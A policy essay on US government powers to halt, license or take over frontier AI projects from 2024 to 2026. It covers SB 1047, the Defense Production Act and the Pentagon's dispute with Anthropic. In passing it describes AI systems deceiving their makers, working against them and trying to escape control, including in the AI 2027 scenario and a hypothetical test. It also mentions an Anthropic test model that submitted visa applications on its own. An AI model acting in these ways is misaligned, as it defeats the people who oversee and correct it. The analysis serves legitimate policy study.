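California came much closer than Congress to passing a law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in August. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It required developers, before training such a model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training run and all copies and modified versions of the model under their control. They also had to write down in advance when they would do this, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters had to be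 able to shut down their customers' work in a similar way.

SB 1047 required companies to be able to shut down their AI models, but it gave no official a general power to order a shutdown. That decision stayed with the company, although the attorney general could sue over violations and ask a judge for an injunction. The bill was therefore quite far from a halt order, but it addressed a prerequisite for one, since a government can't usefully order a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out.

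Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. He wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He did not single out the shutdown duty, and he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

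The criticism of size thresholds is fair, but their great advantage is that a developer can estimate the computation before training starts. It can't test a model's abilities until at least some of the training is done.

The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York do not include the shutdown duty from the vetoed bill, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules. The paper describes the duty as one of the vetoed bill's most controversial provisions. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

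### The Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

A bill introduced in Congress in December 2024 would have set up a review office and banned the deployment of risky models, according to the entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). The bill expired with that Congress. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a Department of Energy testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

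Unlike a full licence to deploy, the testing requirement sets no standard that a model could fail. A developer complies by taking part in the tests and handing over what the department requests. If the tests showed that a model deceives its operators and tries to escape their control, the department would write a report and recommend precautions, but the company could still release the model the next day.

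The bill also defines "deploy" as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use an untested model for its own AI research without breaking the deployment ban. It would still have to give the department information, because the bill's definition of a developer covers anyone who takes steps to start a large enough training run. Officials would have had some of the early warning that Wasil and colleagues found missing, but they would have had no power to act on it.

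The bill left stronger measures for later. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In early 2026, AGORA still listed the bill as proposed but not enacted.

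### Objections, and what 2026 changed

Many critics thought these proposals premature. By May 2025, Altman had moved some way towards their view, telling senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. Wasil and colleagues had already responded to the claim that it was too early to act, arguing that experts might not agree about the danger until it was very close, and that governments routinely plan for pandemics and terrorist attacks without knowing when one will come. This is a good argument for plans and drills, but a weaker one for permits that companies would need from the first day. Mowshowitz, who liked the model bill overall, thought its 10^24 threshold too low.

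The dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download, was harder to settle. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that SB 1047 as introduced would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* replied that people were misrepresenting the bill, which covered only models somewhat larger than any that then existed, or equally capable ones. It was right about the scope, but developers were bound to build larger models. The bill's final text did more to address the objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Green-Lowe promised that the model bill would require regulators to treat open projects fairly. But Mowshowitz argued that a high-concern open model would fail most of that bill's tests for a deployment permit, because a developer that publishes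 its weights can't monitor users, prevent modifications or shut the model down.

Critics also feared that officials would misuse their discretion. Under the model bill, an applicant's reputation would count towards a permit, and Mowshowitz worried that an administration could use this to shut out newcomers or people it disliked. On emergency powers, though, Mowshowitz asked what the critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat, and whether they expected Congress to pass a law in time.

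Events in 2026 weakened the first objection and strengthened the last. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate, most visibly within the Trump administration. In June the administration used export controls against two Anthropic models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. By August the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria", according to a proposal for federal rules by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

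Critics in 2024 worried that a licensing law would give officials too much discretion. Two years later, officials were exercising similar discretion with no such law, and so without the deadlines, appeals and expiry dates that even the model bill contained. The Center for American Progress now wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. CSIS, whose analysis ended in June, concluded that the kill switch had "lost traction". On July 23, two members of the House introduced a bill that would require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

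## The debate over government takeover, 2024–2026

A halt order stops the project but leaves the company in charge of it. After a takeover, officials decide what the project does next, and they might stop it or give it more chips and order faster work. In the best-known calls for a government project in 2024 and 2025, advocates wanted it to move quickly because they feared that China would otherwise build the most capable AI first. Other writers hoped that a single project under state control would be able to slow down. The goal in these proposals is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at practically all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

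### How a government could take over

A government can buy a controlling share of a company without running it. In 2009 the US Treasury took about 61% of General Motors in a rescue and mostly let its managers run it. A few months earlier, when the government was only a lender, the Obama administration had forced out the chief executive as a condition of further loans.

Seizure does not need the owners' consent. Woodrow Wilson seized the railways in December 1917 under a law that Congress had passed the year before, and the owners got them back in 1920. Truman had no such law for the steel mills. An AI company is also harder to seize than a railway, because much of its value lies in what its researchers know, and they can resign. The government would then hold the weights and the data centres without the people who know how to improve the model. (For a government that only wants to stop the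 project, this is no drawback.)

Officials could also set up their own project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists this option alongside nationalisation and a public-private partnership, but leaves open how the government would absorb other developers or prohibit those that refused to comply. An outright ban might be unnecessary, because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, nobody else could do a frontier training run if the government used the DPA to direct enough chips to its own project.

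Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expect a more gradual process, which they call *Soft Nationalization*. They think the government will use more of its many ways to influence AI companies as its security worries grow, with total nationalisation as a last resort. They argue that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that officials probably want only certain kinds of control.

Contracts, security clearances and directives could give officials a great deal of control over a developer while its shareholders keep their shares. Under a large defence contract, a developer might have to move its work to secure sites and accept officials there. If the government classifies the work, only people with a clearance may see it, so whoever grants clearances has a say in who works on the project. In 1954 the government withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that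 designed the atomic bomb, which ended his role in nuclear policy. A directive requires a particular step, such as filling a government order first or holding back a release.

Some of these tools could stop a project. A clause common in federal research contracts lets an official halt the contracted work for 90 days by written order, without going to court. The order would stop only training runs that the government was paying for. In 2025 the government also took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, including some plant closures. A similar share in an AI company could include a veto over new training runs. Officials would have to negotiate for it in advance, as they did with U.S. Steel, which needed approval for its sale to a Japanese buyer.

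A partnership between the US government and AI companies seems much more likely than a seizure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible institutions for frontier AI, notes that the US government has had little interest in large nationalisations for decades. The government would also want the companies' willing help, which they are more likely to give if they can still make a profit. But companies that profit from frontier AI will rarely ask the government to stop its development.

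### The case that takeover means acceleration

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential prediction of a takeover in June 2024, in the chapter "IV. The Project" of *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the government "at the helm" and the leading companies merging "voluntarily" (the quotation marks around "voluntarily" are his). The government's relationship with the companies could resemble the Pentagon's with private contractors such as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The core researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build an enormous computing cluster at record speed.

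Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would decide military power, so a government would not leave it to a start-up, much as it does not leave nuclear weapons to one. In his view, private companies cannot protect their model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and a theft just before an intelligence explosion would wipe out the American lead. Companies also lack a chain of command for such a weapon. He therefore wanted the government to secure the project and win the race, with a large enough lead to use some of it for safety.

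In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal the first recommendation in its annual report. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give their supplies the highest priority rating, so that they had first call on materials. The companies would have stayed private, and the plan had no provision for halting AI development.

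*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) puts security first, and describes US frontier labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies inside them. Outsiders can't verify this, though it would be surprising if no foreign intelligence service had tried to infiltrate them. Better security would make a pause safer, because a rival could not use the time to catch up by stealing the labs' work. It would also make it safer for officials to continue development, which people who want a national project because of China have an obvious reason to do.

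The Trump administration had the same rival in mind. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it said the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* recounts, and it considered a hands-off policy towards the companies the best way to win. Trump left private AI projects alone but in November 2025 ordered the Energy Department to build a government AI platform for scientific research, the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), gave the department 90 days to find computing power at its own laboratories and at companies.

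Aschenbrenner's critics attacked both his forecast and his framing. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the claim of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. That objection was reasonable in 2024, but METR's findings have since weakened it. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that the essay was never a neutral forecast, because telling a government that it is in a race for national survival encourages it to take extraordinary measures, a rival government then does the same, and the dangerous race becomes real. This is hard to test, but the commission's wording fits the pattern quite well, since a Chinese official who read that the United States should race to AGI would have been unlikely to conclude that China could wait.

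### The case that it could slow or secure development

Suppose the leading American developer is two months ahead of another American company and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. Its managers know that if they pause for three months to investigate a worrying result, they will lose their lead at home. If the government merges the two American projects, the merged project can pause for three months and still be ahead of the Chinese one. A merger removes one of the main reasons companies give for refusing to stop, though it does not make them cautious. Anthropic gave that reason when it dropped its pledge to pause alone.

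A merger would also pool both companies' chips. The project could use them to go faster, perhaps extending its lead over China to nine months, and then use the extra time for safety tests. The safety benefit depends on the project using the time this way, and it could instead decide that nine months is too small a lead and aim for twelve.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most careful treatment of centralising AI development. They find that centralising would probably reduce racing between Western developers, but that its effect on the race with China is uncertain. A wider American lead might make that race less intense, because neither side would gain much by cutting corners, but it might also frighten China into a much larger effort.

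Whether a single project would improve security is also uncertain. According to Hadshar and Davidson, it would give spies fewer places to attack, but it would also be the most valuable target in the world, and one successful theft would take everything. Several private projects could have strong security if the government helped each of them, so strong security does not strictly require a merger.

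The note also lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation as possible drawbacks, but these may be benefits for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. Clearances often take months, many AI researchers are foreign citizens who could not easily get them, and defense procurement tends to be slow. A takeover might therefore slow a project even if no one intended it to. But this delay could not be limited to the dangerous work, and safety researchers would wait just as long for their clearances.

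Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising AI development would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. With several developers, a faction that wanted to use AI to seize power would at least face rivals with comparable models. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that researchers try to improve whichever arrangement comes about instead of trying to create a single project.

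### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows one project to two opposite outcomes. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its models to automate AI research. China steals the weights of one model, and by October 2027 the leading Chinese developer is about two months behind. Someone then leaks worrying but inconclusive evidence that OpenBrain's newest model is working against its makers. A joint oversight committee of government officials and company leaders has to decide whether to keep using the model.

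In one ending, the committee orders some quick fixes and carries on, largely because of China. The models keep improving, win the trust of the people around them, and some years later kill nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee restricts the suspect model and brings in outside researchers, who find that it has been deceiving the company. OpenBrain shuts it down and returns to an older model that people can understand better. To preserve the American lead, the president uses the DPA to transfer the chips of rival American companies to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from about 20% to about half. The pause is short, and within months the company is building much stronger models, which a small committee controls.

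Both endings start with the same takeover, and the government doesn't own the company in either. The committee has the authority to wait in both endings but uses it in only one. In the slower ending, a government-backed merger also gives the leading project time for a pause, as the merger's supporters hope.

The scenario has the same uses and limits as the stories Wasil and colleagues wrote about emergency preparedness. It shows, for instance, that a committee without its own technical staff would rely on the company, or on the suspect model, to explain the evidence. Readers can't learn from it how often a real committee would choose to slow down, because its writers decided how the committee voted. They presented the slower ending as a way for people to muddle through with some luck, not as a plan.

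### What happened with the atomic bomb

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the programme to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but companies and universities did much of the work under contract. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, had top priority for scarce materials and a fund that, according to the paper on possible institutions for frontier AI, the government hid from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress. Harry Truman learned the details of the project only after becoming president in April 1945, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

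Many of the scientists had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but hardly anyone else did. Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory never worked harder to speed up the work than in the period after Germany surrendered. In July 1945, about seventy scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused published surrender terms, but the petition never reached him.

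The Manhattan Project is weaker evidence than it seems that state projects carry on after their original reason has gone, because the United States was still at war with Japan. A military committee overseeing the project had discussed the Japanese fleet as a target as early as May 1943. An AI project's first rivalry would probably not end so clearly, so the case is better evidence of how hard it is to raise doubts inside a secret programme.

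The postwar years are a better test, since the country was at peace and the state had full control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it as complete a power to stop a technology as any American agency has had. The commission owned all the fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could produce it. The Act also barred patents on nuclear weapons and restricted information about them, even when a private person had come up with it.

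The American nuclear weapons programme slowed briefly after the war. Scientists went back to their universities, and in March 1946 Hanford shut one of its three reactors to preserve it. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen a year later. By 1949 it had 170. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, and the American stockpile grew to more than 18,000 warheads by 1960 and about 31,000 in 1967.

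The debate over the hydrogen bomb directly tested the government's authority to wait. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build it, and three of the five commissioners also advised against one. The state owned the whole technology, but Truman still decided in January 1950 to go ahead, mainly because the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb too.

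The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did suspend nuclear tests from November 1958 until the Soviets resumed testing in September 1961, though factories kept producing warheads throughout. No company could continue testing during the suspension, which is a real advantage of state control. But each government stopped because the others had stopped, and instruments could detect most violations.

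State ownership also complicated oversight. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and in 1974 Congress concluded that one agency should not do both. It abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that owned the leading AI project would face a similar conflict, because it would be running the project while also deciding whether to halt it.

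### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In 1946 the US government took control of atomic energy, which it had developed and paid for itself, whereas frontier AI was built by private companies with customers, foreign shareholders and competitors. Civilian nuclear power did not exist when Congress created the government monopoly, and once companies wanted to build reactors, Congress changed the law in 1954 to let them own some under licence. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that states rarely nationalise general-purpose technologies. They did not nationalise computers, for instance, although the military was among the first customers. This makes complete state ownership of AI less likely, though a government might still take over one or two of the most advanced projects.

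The largest physical difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI can be copied. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take huge plants to produce. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that model weights can spread worldwide within hours. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow the design of the Manhattan Project's plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still needed four years after Hiroshima to build one. A thief with enough suitable chips could run stolen weights the same day. A state monopoly on AI would therefore be much easier to break than the American nuclear monopoly of 1946, and officials who knew this would be reluctant to give up even a few months of their lead.

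A nuclear warhead deters enemies even while it sits in a bunker. An AI model does its owner little good unless it is running, and running a model that is good at AI research speeds up the project, which a warhead can't do for a weapons program. A state that owns an AI project therefore loses more by pausing than the Atomic Energy Commission did. Because a model runs during research, a dangerous one could also cause harm before any official has decided to use it as a weapon.

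### Shares and a task force, 2026

By early 2026, government takeover had become a practical question. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models brought the subject out of AI safety circles and classified discussions. It argues that whether the United States or China moves to full state control will depend on how each country sees the risks and on whether AI advances suddenly.

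The administration's formal policy was still partnership. An executive order from early June (Federal Register, 2026) committed the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector" on AI innovation and security. Later that week, a national security memorandum told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Neither document was intended to slow AI development. Both fit the soft nationalisation that Cheng and Katzke had predicted, because they tied the companies and the security agencies closer together without changing who owned the companies.

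In June, Trump also said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part. A few weeks later, Altman reportedly suggested that all the leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

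A 5% stake would give the public some of the profits but would fall short of a takeover, because an ordinary 5% shareholder can't stop a training run. When the government took roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to take no board seat and to vote with the board on most matters. A stake could also make the government less likely to order a halt. If a developer were worth $1 trillion, the government's 5% would be worth $50 billion, and a halt order would reduce that value.

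The idea had opponents on both left and right. Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican senator, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, had both opposed the administration's earlier investments, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked the Republicans' change of heart. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), placed the proposals in a long line of demands for central management of new technologies, which people have justified by safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. These reasons would lead to different projects, since a government that took over to protect jobs might slow deployment and leave research alone, while one that took over to share the wealth would want the company to grow.

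On October 30, the journalist Spencer Ackerman made a more radical proposal, calling for full nationalisation. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with "oligarchs". This is a serious argument about who should control AI, but the comparison can also be used against nationalisation, because the American government built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons after taking sole control of them.

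Trump had meanwhile chosen a much looser arrangement, an accord on superintelligence that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29. It is voluntary and relies on internal controls, audits and oversight by the companies' own boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

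On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead, but did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), although its name suggests something like Aschenbrenner's project. The task force was also to consult consumers, religious organisations and the AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

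The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for the companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications.

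A reporting system would fill one of the gaps that Wasil and colleagues found in 2024. But a task force can't give itself legal powers. To stop or take over a project, its members would still need a statute, a contract or the company's consent. They have asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

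## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, February 2026

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to get the company's models without limits on their military use. The DPA was the first statute that the Trump administration threatened to use against an AI developer. Few peacetime laws give a president as much control over private industry, so a government that wanted a company to stop developing AI would probably consider the DPA too.

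### What the act allows

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. Congress let four of the act's seven titles lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those four covered requisitions, wage and price ceilings, labour disputes, and consumer and property loans. Titles I, III and VII remain.

Title I contains the compulsory powers. Officials mostly use it to issue priority orders. An agency attaches a rating to a contract, and the supplier must fill that contract before any unrated one. If a factory has promised its next turbine to a power company and the Navy places a rated order for one, the Navy gets the turbine. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them routine.

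The president can also use Title I to make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities", deciding who gets them and for what purpose. During the Korean War, officials used allocation to divide aluminium, copper and other metals between military and civilian factories. Presidents have barely used allocation since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

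Title III lets the president offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to companies that expand production of something the military needs. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA work since fiscal year 2020, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

Title VII contains the definitions and some unrelated powers. One lets the government demand information from companies. Another lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Such an agreement might help if the leading AI developers wanted to pause together but feared those suits. It would not bind a developer that refused to join.

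The lapsed Title II would have suited a takeover best. It let the president requisition equipment and supplies, with payment to the owner, if the need was immediate and the government had tried every other way of getting them on fair terms. The government could also take land or buildings by condemning them in court, but its lawyers in the steel case dismissed that procedure as "much too cumbersome". Since 1953 the DPA has contained no general power to take property. A president can use it to buy a data centre's computing time, and perhaps to decide what the chips are used for, but not to take ownership.

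### The expiry date

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. It has lapsed twice in the last forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and in December 2025 extended it again to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

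A lapse in the DPA matters a good deal for anyone planning a halt. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts but could arguably still place rated orders under some existing contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's guide, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The provisions on voluntary agreements and the provision that protects companies from lawsuits over what they do to comply with a DPA order never expire.

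In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Defense Production Act (DPA) to September 30, 2031. In June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed attaching the same extension to another House bill. The Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. A stopgap spending law of September 2 extended some other expiring programmes, such as cybersecurity information sharing, to December 11 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). Officials were still steering DPA money to energy projects in late October, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). That spending doesn't settle whether the compulsory powers in Title I survived September 30, because agencies can still carry out contracts they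 signed before a lapse. A president who wanted to use Title I in December 2026 would first have to establish whether those powers were still in force.

### The reporting rule of 2023

The government first used the DPA on AI in President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, which relied on the power in Title VII to require information from companies. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the weights, and the results of its safety tests. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that threshold. No known model had reached it when Biden signed the order. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23 operations. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

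In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning this into quarterly reports that would also cover a company's plans for the next six months. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans had called the reporting duty "overreach", and it did stretch a power that officials had mainly used to survey industrial capacity. Under the duty, officials would learn about a large training run before it finished, and perhaps before it started, without relying on the developer's goodwill, but nobody gained the authority to stop the run.

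### The ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public, but they still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits existed only on paper. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. (A halt order addressed to Anthropic would have the same gap, since the company could not switch off the Pentagon's copies.)

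In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance, partly because it thought Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" wording.

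Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and shut it out of government work, or it might invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat contradicted the first, because it implied that the Pentagon needed a supplier it was also prepared to label too dangerous to buy from.

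Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth never invoked the DPA, but a little over an hour after Trump's order he announced the supply-chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

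The ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic came closer to a halt than anything else in the dispute. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, both of which sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had taken Hegseth's post literally and cut Anthropic off, its training runs and most of its business would have stopped. The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower. It excluded the company from purchases for sensitive military systems but did not require its suppliers to stop doing business with it.

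### Contract limits and forced retraining

No court ruled on the DPA threat, because Hegseth dropped it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the supply-chain case, published the Lawfare analysis the day after the meeting. He argued that the legality of a DPA order would depend on whether the Pentagon demanded the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions or ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's own safety restrictions.

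The underlying dispute is whether the DPA can make a company supply something it doesn't sell. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have said that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly, and that it didn't. The Commerce Department's regulations give his view some support, because they let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise.

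If the Pentagon had wanted only to remove the contract limits, its lawyers would have argued that it was asking for the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. They could also have pointed out that the president may allocate services on whatever conditions national defense seems to require. Anthropic would have replied that the limits were part of the service and that it did not sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks either side could have won, but that the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

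Forced retraining would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government does have a textual argument, since the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Pentagon would have started from a stronger position, because the DPA explicitly authorises compulsion, whereas the FBI was relying on an old law that fills gaps in the courts' powers. But the Pentagon would also have faced an untested First Amendment claim that it was forcing Anthropic to build values the company rejects into its own model.

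Rozenshtein also thought that Hegseth might not need to win in court, because a credible threat can make a company give in. Several of Anthropic's competitors had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic did not give in, but it was turning down one customer. A company ordered to stop its main research project would have more reason to fight, and much more to lose from a criminal conviction. It would most likely obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days.

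### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth based the supply-chain designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9. So far it has won in California and lost in Washington, D.C.

The California case concerned a 2010 law that Congress passed out of fear that foreign enemies would tamper with military computer systems. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26, in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, and the government appealed. On August 27 Lin gave Anthropic final judgment on nearly all its claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and the Fifth by denying the company a chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the law did not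 let Hegseth tell contractors to stop dealing with the company. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's own authority, and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

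The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets its AI during a war. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the government.

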